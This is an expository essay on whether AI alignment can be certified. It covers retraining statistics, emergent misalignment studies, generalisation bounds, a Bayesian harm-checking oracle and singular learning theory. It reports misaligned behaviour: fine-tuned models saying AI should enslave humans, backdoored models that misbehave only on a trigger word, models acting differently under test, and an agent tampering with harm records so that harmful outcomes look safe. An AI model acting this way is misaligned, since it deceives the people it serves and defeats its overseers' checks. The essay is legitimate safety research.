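Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1 training run in 100 produces a model with some flaw. The reasoning behind the rule of three applies too, with training runs in place of inputs. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of n runs without a flawed model would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the developer needs 299 such runs to make the claim with 95% confidence.

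For models like those of Tice and colleagues, this would take about six million chip-hours, or roughly eight months on 1,000 chips. Those models are small by current standards, and a developer trains a frontier model only once. If the flaw doesn't appear in that one run, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it appears in fewer than 95% of runs.

Even 299 clean runs are enough only if the tests would catch every flawed model. The flawed models from the imaginary recipe B, for example, pass a test on twenty inputs about nine times in ten, so 299 clean results would show only that fewer than about 10% of runs have a flaw like that.

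Comparing two datasets also takes many training runs. If a change to the data reduces the share of flawed runs from 5% to 1%, a developer needs roughly 280 runs on each dataset to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

For a developer about to release one particular model, retraining helps only to the extent that the retrained models share its flaws.

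### One hundred copies of BERT

An older experiment shows how much the outcome of training can depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and saw the same examples, but differed in the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final layer that chooses the answer.

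Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. In ordinary examples, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. The shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

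This is a serious problem for data ablations with one run per dataset. Two copies trained on identical data could differ by more than 60 points on these sentences, so a researcher who had also changed the data might attribute the whole difference to that change. The ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because all the copies scored about the same on it.

However, the copies performed fairly consistently on five of the special test's six main categories. On the ordinary test, any two copies agreed on about 93% of the answers. Chance affected the results mainly where the training data left open whether to use the shortcut.

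### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow bad habit could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several further ones. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with insecure code and no explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

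The researchers used control datasets to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. They concluded that the effect probably depended on the intention the examples implied. Data ablation is most useful in cases like this, where the controls ruled out the simple explanation that insecure code is harmful in itself.

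*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the original publication found the effect highly unexpected. A narrower rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", would also have fitted the training examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues later showed that a broad change of persona (the character the model adopts) is easier for the model to learn. This resembles the concern of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that training may favour a simple solution over the intended one.

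Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before training a model on narrow examples, they averaged its activations on those examples. They measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After training, prompts closer to the average tended to produce more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They found no such pattern when they instead used prompts to make a model play an evil character.

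This result is impressive, but it predicts only which prompts will be affected when the narrow training causes broad harm, not whether such emergent misalignment will occur. The researchers already knew that it had. They also grouped the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out differences between individual prompts.

Li and colleagues also found that the form of the data affects misalignment. When they rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. In another experiment, they identified the pattern of activations associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then ablated (switched off) that pattern in a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model became more misaligned, so an ablation that works on one model may worsen misalignment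 in another with different training data.

Rewriting examples can also change several properties at once. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a case in which a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later attributed most of this effect to differences in answer length. When they made the lengths comparable, the models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper therefore treats the whole phenomenon as more brittle than earlier work suggested.

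How misaligned a model appears also depends on the test. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers and revealed misalignment in some models that had seemed unaffected. They also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A data ablation whose tests left out the trigger would have found no effect.

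In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, using eight models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. A change to the data might therefore leave the overall rate the same while replacing one kind of failure with a worse one.

### Small models and mixed data

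Since developers cannot retrain a frontier model hundreds of times, they have to experiment on smaller or cheaper models and assume that the results carry over. They may not. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models, but occurred in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. A developer who first tried the insecure-code dataset on a weak model might have concluded that the dataset was safe.

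Turner and colleagues, however, designed other datasets that produced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. So a small model can reproduce a failure of this kind with suitable data, but the researchers already knew which failure they were trying to reproduce. Choosing suitable data is much harder for a failure that nobody has seen.

Training on a single topic may also be a poor model of ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models trained on narrow datasets, including some with emergent misalignment. Researchers could work out a model's training topic from how its activations had changed on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the narrow dataset mostly removed these traces. A dataset may therefore have a different effect alone than in a realistic mixture.

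Data from different stages of training can also interact. Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model somewhat more misaligned before its further training. But after all four models received the same further training, the one trained on these documents chose misaligned options less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Each model was trained only once, so chance could also have contributed. If the reversal is real, researchers who stopped the experiment after pretraining would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how these documents affect the final model.

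Testing every interaction between data sources is impractical. With 20 sources, a developer would need 20 retrainings to remove each source in turn and another 190 to remove each pair. Testing every combination would take about a million, not counting repeat runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

### The dispute over trial and error

The simplest argument for trial and error is that it has worked so far. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who argue that alignment needs more theory, accept that machine learning reached its present capabilities with essentially no theoretical understanding of how structure relates to generalisation. They also call current alignment methods surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants. If small changes in training routinely produced very different models, the success of these methods would be hard to explain.

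There is also direct evidence that training is regular. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues found that separately trained networks are often connected by paths through parameter space along which the loss stays low, which suggests that training does not lead them to unrelated solutions. The BERT copies are a partial exception. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research which found that copies relying on shared words and copies using grammar lay in separate low-loss regions. Training was regular enough to produce two recognisable kinds of model, but the data did not determine which kind a given run would produce.

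Regularity makes ablations more informative, since researchers need fewer runs to learn a dataset's usual effect. Rare failures are no easier to find, because if every run produces the same rare flaw, all the retrained models will pass the same tests.

Defenders of trial and error can also point to theory's poor record here. Li and colleagues say that Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and that existing accounts of training did not explain it. Experiments then identified which datasets cause it and which prompts it affects. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could certify a model using current theory. But it is no evidence that experiments will find the next unexpected failure before release, since the experimenters did not expect this one either.

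Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to the case for trial and error by comparing AI to steam engines. Engineers first improved steam engines by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and safety came to require a deeper understanding of thermodynamics. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that advanced AI may likewise push the world into conditions far from those in its training data, where past experience is a poor guide.

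The comparison does support the point that a model's good behaviour in familiar situations does not show that it is safe in unfamiliar ones. An engine that runs safely at low pressure may still fail at high pressure, and a theory that relates pressure to temperature can help engineers reason about conditions they have not tried.

But boilers are much easier to reason about than neural networks. Whether a boiler bursts depends largely on a few measurable quantities, such as the pressure of the steam and the strength of the metal. Engineers can test a boiler above its working pressure, leave a margin and fit a safety valve. Nobody has identified a comparable quantity for alignment failures, and a boiler cannot detect a test and behave differently because of it. Even with a complete theory of steam, engineers would still have to inspect a boiler to find a cracked plate.

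The order of events also fits the analogy poorly. In the paper's own account, deadly accidents came first and prompted the investigations, so the warnings came from trial and error. This history supports the view that theory eventually becomes necessary, but it gives no reason to expect the theory before the first disaster.

People have long used other technologies without a theory of how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and modern trials can show that a drug works when nobody fully understands why. But a trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators continue to collect reports after a drug goes on sale and can withdraw it. Trial and error is enough for drugs partly because, when a rare side effect harms some patients before anyone notices it, everyone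 else can still respond. That might not be possible after a catastrophic AI failure.

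## What standard generalisation theorems can guarantee

Learning theory already has theorems, called generalisation bounds, that put an upper limit on how often a trained model errs on new data from the same distribution as its training data. The simplest of these bounds extends the rule of three.

### A bound from description length

The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on a model's error rate after n tests without an error, but it applies only if the model was final before the tests. A developer therefore cannot use it on the training examples. Training picks a model because it does well on those examples, and among enough candidates, some will fit them by luck.

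To correct for this, the developer fixes a code for describing models before seeing the data. No codeword may be the beginning of another. The length of a model's codeword is its description length. The formulas are simplest when this is in nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Give a model with a description of k nats the share δe⁻ᵏ of the allowed failure probability δ. Because no codeword begins another, the shares of all the models add up to at most δ.
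2. A model with an error rate above ε gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. Set e^(−εn) equal to the model's share, δe⁻ᵏ, and solve for ε.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that makes no errors on the training examples satisfies

error rate ≤ (k + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If k is zero and δ is 5%, this is the rule of three again.

Suppose a model compresses to 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes), or about 69 million nats. To bound its error rate at one in a million, the developer needs about 7 × 10¹³ independent training examples (69 million ÷ 0.000001), and the model must get all of them right. If the developer could collect fresh examples after training, 3 million would be enough for the same bound. Description-length bounds are a poor substitute for a test when fresh examples are available. They are more useful when labelled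 examples are too scarce to set some aside for testing, and they also help explain why models large enough to memorise their training data generalise at all.

If the model makes some training errors, a standard bound is

error rate ≤ training error rate + √((k + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With this formula, the developer would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ examples to bring the last term down to one in a million. Other bounds are tighter when the training error is low, but they cannot be much tighter than the bound for the error-free case.

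### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds refine this idea by replacing the single model with a probability distribution over models. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a distribution P, called the prior. After training, the developer chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, which favours models that fit the data. The theorem limits the average error rate of models drawn from Q. Apart from small corrections, the description length k gives way to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

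KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q,

which measures how far the data moved Q away from P. If Q puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which corresponds to a description length.

Spreading Q out tightens the guarantee when many parameter settings work equally well. Suppose a million settings all fit the data, and the prior gives each a probability of 10⁻¹². If Q puts all its weight on one of them, its KL divergence from the prior is ln(10¹²), or 27.6 nats. If Q is spread evenly over all of them, the divergence is only 13.8 nats, but the guarantee then covers only the average over Q. If one in every thousand models in Q has a dangerous flaw, the average error rate can still be low.

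The prior cannot depend on the data used in the bound, but it can depend on anything that came before that data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this to a late stage of training, when a model is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The pretrained model is fixed by then, so the description only has to cover the changes to its parameters. The certificate that Lamb and colleagues computed for a safety judge likewise depended on the length of the code for its fine-tuning.

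This is promising for alignment, because developers usually align a model by making changes to a pretrained one. If those changes could be compressed to 10,000 bits, a bound of one in a million would require about 7 billion error-free examples, instead of 7 × 10¹³. Seven billion is still over two thousand times as many as a fresh test would need.

The description can also leave out the parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) builds on a theorem by Blum and Langford, in which the description only has to specify the labels the model gives to a fixed pool of examples. The developer splits this pool at random into a training set and a test set, and the theorem bounds the error on the test set.

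### The best bounds for language models

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than a trivial limit, such as an error rate of at most 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous results that classical methods give on large models largely to the immense number of parameters. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes about 78 billion nats to describe before compression. Even if the model made no training errors, its bound would be vacuous unless it was trained on more than 78 billion independent examples.

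Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted each document as one example, so they had relatively few examples and had to compress the models severely. The compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token, rather than each document, as an example. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the researchers used a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. With far more examples, they needed less compression and could obtain bounds for models in practical use. They measured the errors of LLaMA 2 models, compressed to about two bits per parameter, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. They proved that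 the 7-billion-parameter version's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version was higher, at 58.3%, because the penalty for its longer description outweighed the gain from its better predictions.

The newest bounds come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. Their method describes a model by the information needed to repeat its training:

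1. A "student" model generates many possible batches of training text, using a random number generator with a known seed.
2. A "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects one batch. The selection rule makes the chosen batches statistically equivalent to text from the teacher.
3. The researchers record the number of the chosen batch, and the student trains on it.
4. The process repeats with the updated student.

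Anyone who has the untrained student, the seed and the list of numbers can rebuild the trained student. When the student and teacher already make similar predictions, each number takes few bits to record.

With 20 training tokens per parameter, a common compute-efficient ratio, the description took about one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from compressing a model to four bits per parameter, even if that compression did no damage, and they improved as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the trend continues, the gap between training loss and the bound will eventually vanish.

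Even so, these bounds are far too loose to certify a model against rare failures. Suppose a model could be described in one bit per parameter, made no errors on its training data, and had 20 training tokens per parameter, each counted as an independent example. The simple bound on its error rate would still be 0.69/20, or about 3.5%, whatever the size of the model. To reach one in a million with the same data, the description would have to shrink to about one bit for every 35,000 parameters. The guarantee also covers only the student, not the teacher it approximates, so a developer would have to deploy the student to benefit.

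### What a tighter bound would leave out

Even a much tighter bound would concern an average over the training distribution. Hilton's model that misbehaves only in 2032 could satisfy any such bound if its training data contained nothing that looked like 2032. The token-level bounds of Lotfi and colleagues are narrower still. They cover fresh draws of the next token in the dataset's texts, but not new texts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounds are informative anyway, because the next token is often hard to predict from the text so far. Across GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence about ordinary ability, though, and a very able model can still have a rare flaw.

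The bound also applies to the loss the developer measured, which may differ from what the developer wanted. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer flattery, a model that flatters everyone will have a low loss, and a tight bound would guarantee that it keeps flattering people. Lotfi and colleagues provide a mild example of this mismatch. The chat versions of LLaMA had looser bounds than the originals because training for conversation made them worse at predicting general text, but few users would consider them worse assistants.

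The theorems are correct despite these two problems, and they apply to any loss with a limited range, including one that is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. But to use that loss, someone has to recognise catastrophes, and the training distribution has to contain the situations in which they could occur.

### Generalising from some requirements to others

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to account for the difference between the measured loss and the intended goal with a framework called Aligned-PAC learning. A developer has many requirements instead of one loss, and each requirement has its own loss, input distribution and highest acceptable average loss. The training requirements are a random sample from a larger population of requirements. Misalignment is the probability that a model violates a requirement drawn at random from that population.

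They prove that a developer can check a finished model as follows:

1. Draw 2 ln(1/δ)/ε new requirements from the population.
2. Test the model on ln 2/(2γ²) new examples for each.
3. Accept the model only if its average loss is within the limit for every requirement.

If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the draws are independent, a model that exceeds the limit by more than γ on more than a fraction ε of requirements passes with probability at most δ. With ε at 1%, γ at 0.05 and δ at 5%, the developer needs 600 requirements with 139 examples each, or about 83,000 tests.

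The margin γ can hide rare failures. If one requirement is never to reveal a password, a model that reveals it 4% of the time exceeds the limit by less than 0.05, so this certificate does not count the violation. With γ at one in a million, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10¹¹ examples per requirement. For requirements that allow no failures, a direct calculation gives only about 700,000 each, but 600 such requirements would still need about 420 million tests.

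A harder problem is how many requirements a model must learn before it will satisfy ones it has never seen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave this open, noting only that elementary bounds are possible under restrictive assumptions. The description-length bound indicates the scale if each requirement counts as an example and each violation as an error. For a model that compresses to 100 million bits, satisfying about 7 billion training requirements would guarantee that it violates at most 1% of all requirements in the population. A practical theorem would have to use some other fact about the requirements or how networks learn them.

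The paper's theorem about training covers only the requirements used in training. It assumes that some available model can satisfy almost every requirement by some margin, and that an optimiser can get close to the lowest possible average loss, however the developer weights the requirements. The developer trains one model after another, each time giving more weight to requirements that earlier models violated. The final system picks one of these models at random whenever someone uses it.

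This could require a very large number of models. With 1,000 requirements, 95% confidence and a remaining margin of 0.1, the theorem shows that about 32,000 models are enough. The guarantee also covers only the average over these models, so some of them may violate requirements badly.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose the population of requirements and look for missing ones, but they acknowledge that this system might have the same blind spots as the model it checks.

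### Bounding the risk of one action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action before an AI system takes it, rather than averaging over situations. The check blocks the action if a bound on its probability of causing harm is too high.

The check uses a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, which the system updates as it collects data, and each predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. The system multiplies each theory's updated probability by its predicted probability of harm, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. Here is an invented example:

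| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 30% | 0.027 |
| C | 1% | 100% | 0.01 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the bound is 30%. This is much more cautious than relying on theory A, the most probable theory.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound is eventually correct under certain assumptions. The observations must be independent draws from the distribution that the true theory describes. The theories must form a list, which may be infinite, and the true theory must be on it with a prior probability above zero. No two theories may predict the same distribution of observations. Given enough data, the true theory then becomes the most probable and stays so. From that point, any theory with a larger product than the true theory must predict a higher probability of harm, since it cannot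 be more probable.

The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. In the example, the bound of 30% is too low if theory C is true, and the system cannot tell from the data whether it has enough for the guarantee to apply. Other results cover observations that are not independent. Their bounds hold with some probability, and a higher probability generally means a looser bound.

The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. Nobody can be sure that a list of theories includes the true one. If it doesn't, belief may settle on the theories that best predict the observations, and these may not predict harm correctly. Two theories might also agree about every observation and disagree only about what happens when a hidden trigger appears. The theorem assumes there are no such pairs, although they are what makes a hidden flaw hard to detect. If the more optimistic theory starts with a higher prior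 probability, no amount of data will correct this.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have a working safeguard. They leave collecting data about harm to future work, and the system would have to approximate the probabilities of the theories. They also describe how an agent might interfere with how harm is recorded so that harmful outcomes look safe.

### Arguments that no amount of data is enough

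Some researchers go further and argue that a guarantee of safety is impossible in principle. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, offers several mathematical arguments for this. The one most relevant to generalisation bounds has two steps:

1. Safe policies have measure zero in the space of a network's parameters. (A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, and a set of measure zero has no volume, just as a line has no area.)
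2. If the prior therefore gives safe policies a probability of zero, no finite amount of data can give them a positive probability. If every unsafe policy also has a risk of at least some positive minimum, the average risk after training will be at least that minimum.

The second step is valid given its assumptions, but the first is not. Yao defines a safety margin for each network and calls a network safe if its margin is at least ε. He then argues that a small change to a safe network's parameters can always make it unsafe. But Yao also states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the parameters. If any network has a margin above ε, small enough changes will keep it above ε, so that network lies inside a region of safe networks with positive volume.

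Even if unsafe networks did lie arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe ones could still have positive volume. For example, every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1.

The paper's simulation illustrates that a small share of policies can count as safe if safety tolerates small errors. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 0.372% had a probability of harm below 1%. Narrowing the prior to this group would add only ln(1/0.00372), or about 5.6 nats, to the complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound.

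Yao also tries to prove that the measure-zero result carries over from perfect safety to any small tolerance. The proof treats the policies within a larger tolerance as a subset of those within a smaller one. In fact, the larger tolerance includes every policy within the smaller one, since any policy with an error rate below one in a billion also has an error rate below one in a million. The set of perfectly safe policies can therefore have measure zero even if the set of policies within a small tolerance has positive measure.

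The conclusion also depends on a diffuse prior, which spreads probability over a continuous space so that no single network has positive probability. Description-length bounds instead use a prior that can give a network with a k-bit description a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. Any network stored in a computer has a finite description, so if at least one safe network can be stored, such a prior gives safe networks a positive probability, and a finite amount of data can be enough. That amount may still be impractical, as the figure of 7 × 10¹³ examples shows.

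The assumed minimum risk is another weakness. If an unsafe policy can fail on just one of 2²⁰⁰ equally likely inputs, the minimum is 2⁻²⁰⁰. Proving that the risk cannot go below that does not rule out certifying a failure rate of one in a billion. The paper's argument that checking safety is computationally intractable is similarly limited, because it covers tolerances smaller than the probability of a single input.

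Some of the paper's other claims are better supported, such as the claim that an unsafe policy can pass any finite set of tests. Cryptographic results also show that inspecting a model cannot feasibly reveal some deliberately planted flaws.

These results rule out certifying every possible model from tests or inspection alone, but they leave open a certificate that relies on assumptions about which models training is likely to produce, the subject of singular learning theory. The information such a certificate requires depends on how rare safe models are under the prior. If their share is 2⁻¹⁰, singling them out takes about 7 nats. If it is 2 to the power of minus 100 million, it takes 69 million nats, the same as in the first example.

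## How singular learning theory predicts structure from training data

Many different networks can fit the same training data, and singular learning theory is an attempt to predict which of them training will produce. It starts from the loss landscape, which gives the loss for every setting of a network's parameters. If a network had only two parameters, the landscape would be a surface with valleys where the network fits the data well. The same idea applies to real networks, which can have billions of parameters. Two equally deep valleys can contain networks that work differently inside, and the theory compares the valleys' shapes as well as their depths.

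### The Bayesian posterior

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which considers every parameter setting at once and updates how probable each one is. A prior distribution gives each setting w a starting probability. Let L(w) be the average, over n examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The probability it gives to all n correct answers together is then e^(−nL(w)), so by Bayes' rule

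posterior probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × e^(−nL(w)).

In a PAC-Bayes bound the developer can choose any posterior, but here the prior and the data determine it.

Small differences in loss matter more as the data grows. If one setting's loss is 0.01 lower than another's, the data favours it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, after 1,000 examples, and by e¹⁰⁰ after 10,000.

A single setting of a network's parameters has almost no probability, so the useful quantity is the total probability of a region of settings. A region with a slightly higher loss can have a higher total if it contains many more settings that fit about equally well. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls such regions internal models and describes Bayesian learning as a selection between them as the dataset grows. Developers instead train networks by gradient descent, which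 is still only hypothesized to make similar selections.

### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics usually assumes that a model is regular, which means that any small change to its parameters changes its predictions. The loss around the best parameters is then shaped like a bowl, and the posterior narrows around the bottom as the number of training examples grows.

Neural networks break this assumption. Murfet gave a simple example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP. Many networks use units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged.

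Every unit of this kind has that freedom, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another. Other kinds of freedom depend on the solution. If the weight on a unit's output is zero, the weights going into that unit can take any value, so a solution that uses fewer units has more of this freedom.

Statisticians call models with such freedom singular. The formal test is whether the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters, has an inverse. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) explains that the matrix has no inverse for a neural network, so the standard results about regular models do not apply.

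### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how constrained a solution is. Take a solution w* at the bottom of a valley, and let V(ε) be the total prior probability of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^LLC.

If the LLC is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so relatively many nearby settings work almost as well as w*. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the LLC as the number of bits needed to specify a setting twice as close to the best achievable loss.

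Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the loss a²b² as an example of a singular landscape. The loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, so its lowest points form a cross. The table compares it with a²+b², an ordinary bowl, for a and b between −1 and 1.

| Loss below | Share of settings, a²+b² | Share of settings, a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

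For the bowl, reducing the loss limit by a factor of 100 reduces the share by a factor of 100, so the exponent is 1. For the cross, the share falls by a factor of about 6 and then about 7. This factor slowly approaches 10 as the limit shrinks, so the exponent is 1/2. (The approach is slow because the exact formula for the volume also contains a power of log(1/ε).)

When the loss near a solution is a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. In Murfet's example, a network has ten parameters, and the loss near its most accurate solution is a sum of ten squares, so the LLC is 5. The loss near a less accurate solution might have only eight squares, which would leave two parameters free and give an LLC of 4. A regular model with d parameters always has an LLC of d/2.

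Learning coefficients are harder to find for real networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) explains that finding one exactly generally takes a separate mathematical analysis for each model. Mathematicians have done this for deep linear networks, for example, but those are much simpler than the networks used in practice.

For larger networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at the trained parameters and take many small steps, each combining a move downhill with a random nudge and a pull back towards the start. They then calculate

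estimated LLC = N × (average loss along the way − loss at the start),

where N is usually n / log n. With a million examples, N is about 72,400, so if the loss rises by 0.001 on average, the estimated LLC is about 72.

### The free energy formula

The posterior probability of a region now follows from its loss and its LLC:

1. Near w*, write the loss as L(w*) + K(w), where K(w) is the excess loss. The region's total weight is e^(−nL(w*)) multiplied by the sum of prior probability × e^(−nK(w)) over all its settings.
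2. If K(w) is well below 1/n, the factor e^(−nK(w)) is close to 1. If K(w) is well above 1/n, the factor is close to zero. The sum is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−LLC).
3. The region's weight is thus roughly e^(−nL(w*)) × n^(−LLC). Taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

free energy ≈ n × loss + LLC × log n.

A region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. The first term of the formula penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity. With a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so each additional unit of LLC has to lower the total loss over all the examples by about 13.8 nats to offset the complexity penalty. Watanabe proved a precise version of the formula under technical conditions, with further terms that grow more slowly than log n.

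The LLC also affects how well the learned model generalises. If some setting of the network describes the data perfectly, the expected excess loss on new data after n training examples is about LLC/n, using the LLC of the simplest perfect solution. An LLC of 1,000 would mean an excess loss of about 0.001 nats after a million examples. Like the bounds in the previous section, this estimate is an average over the training distribution. Those bounds hold at any n, whereas this estimate is an approximation that improves as n grows.

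### How long a rare failure can survive

Levine describes a standard case of misgeneralisation in which an agent was supposed to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right instead. In a hypothetical version, the agent learns from recordings of a person who always goes for the coin. Each example consists of a screen and the person's next move. In a few examples the coin is somewhere else, so the rule "go to the coin" fits the recordings better than "move right". But "move right" may be simpler, because it requires no mechanism for finding the coin.

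Let Δloss be the extra loss of the simpler solution, and ΔLLC the extra LLC of the more accurate one. Subtracting their free energies gives

log(odds in favour of the simpler solution) ≈ ΔLLC × log n − Δloss × n.

Since n grows much faster than log n, the more accurate solution eventually becomes more probable, but the simpler one can stay ahead for a long time. The odds are even when

n / log n = ΔLLC / Δloss.

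This trade-off is called internal model selection, and it is why Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training may favour a simple solution over the intended one.

To apply the condition to rare failures, suppose the two rules disagree on a fraction p of the examples, and the simpler rule's loss is c nats higher on each of those. Its average loss over all the examples is then pc nats higher. If c is 1, the accurate rule gives the correct move about 2.7 times the probability that the simpler rule does. The following table uses invented values of 10 for ΔLLC and 1 for c.

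| How often the rules disagree (p) | Examples until the accurate rule is more probable | Disagreements among those examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 120,000 | 120 |
| 1 in a million | 190 million | 190 |
| 1 in a billion | 260 billion | 260 |

The odds become even once the disagreements have raised the simpler rule's total loss by ΔLLC × log n nats. At c nats per disagreement, that takes about (ΔLLC / c) × log n disagreements, a number that changes much less with their frequency than the number of examples does. This suggests that a developer who knows which situations matter should add more of them to the training data. Raising their frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand would reduce the number of examples needed from 190 million to 120,000.

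The result depends heavily on ΔLLC, which nobody knows in advance. If ΔLLC were 10,000 instead of 10, a disagreement rate of one in a million would require 260 billion examples, including 260,000 disagreements.

In the table's second row, finding the flaw takes far fewer examples than training it away. If the simpler rule fails on every input where the two rules disagree, about 3 million random tests would have a 95% chance of including a failure. But the simpler rule would remain more probable until the training data contained 190 million examples.

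The switch is sudden. In the same row, the odds go from about 24,000 to 1 in favour of the simpler rule after 180 million examples to about 7,000 to 1 against it after 200 million. The number of disagreements in a real dataset would vary by chance, which could move the switch by about 15 million examples in either direction. Murfet told Filan that such jumps between qualitatively different solutions are the main difference between Bayesian learning in singular models and in regular ones.

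### When the training data never separates two solutions

Now suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in every recording. Both rules fit equally well, so Δloss is zero, and the formula becomes

odds in favour of the simpler solution ≈ constant × n^ΔLLC.

If ΔLLC is 2 and there are a million examples, the odds are about 10¹² to 1, ignoring the constant. Ten times as many examples would multiply the odds by 100.

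Singular learning theory might, for example, certify that, given the training data and certain assumptions, a training run has about a one in 10¹² chance of learning the unintended solution instead of the intended one. To demonstrate this failure rate by retraining, a developer would need about 3 trillion runs without a flawed model, so the theory could in principle support a much stronger claim than experiments can.

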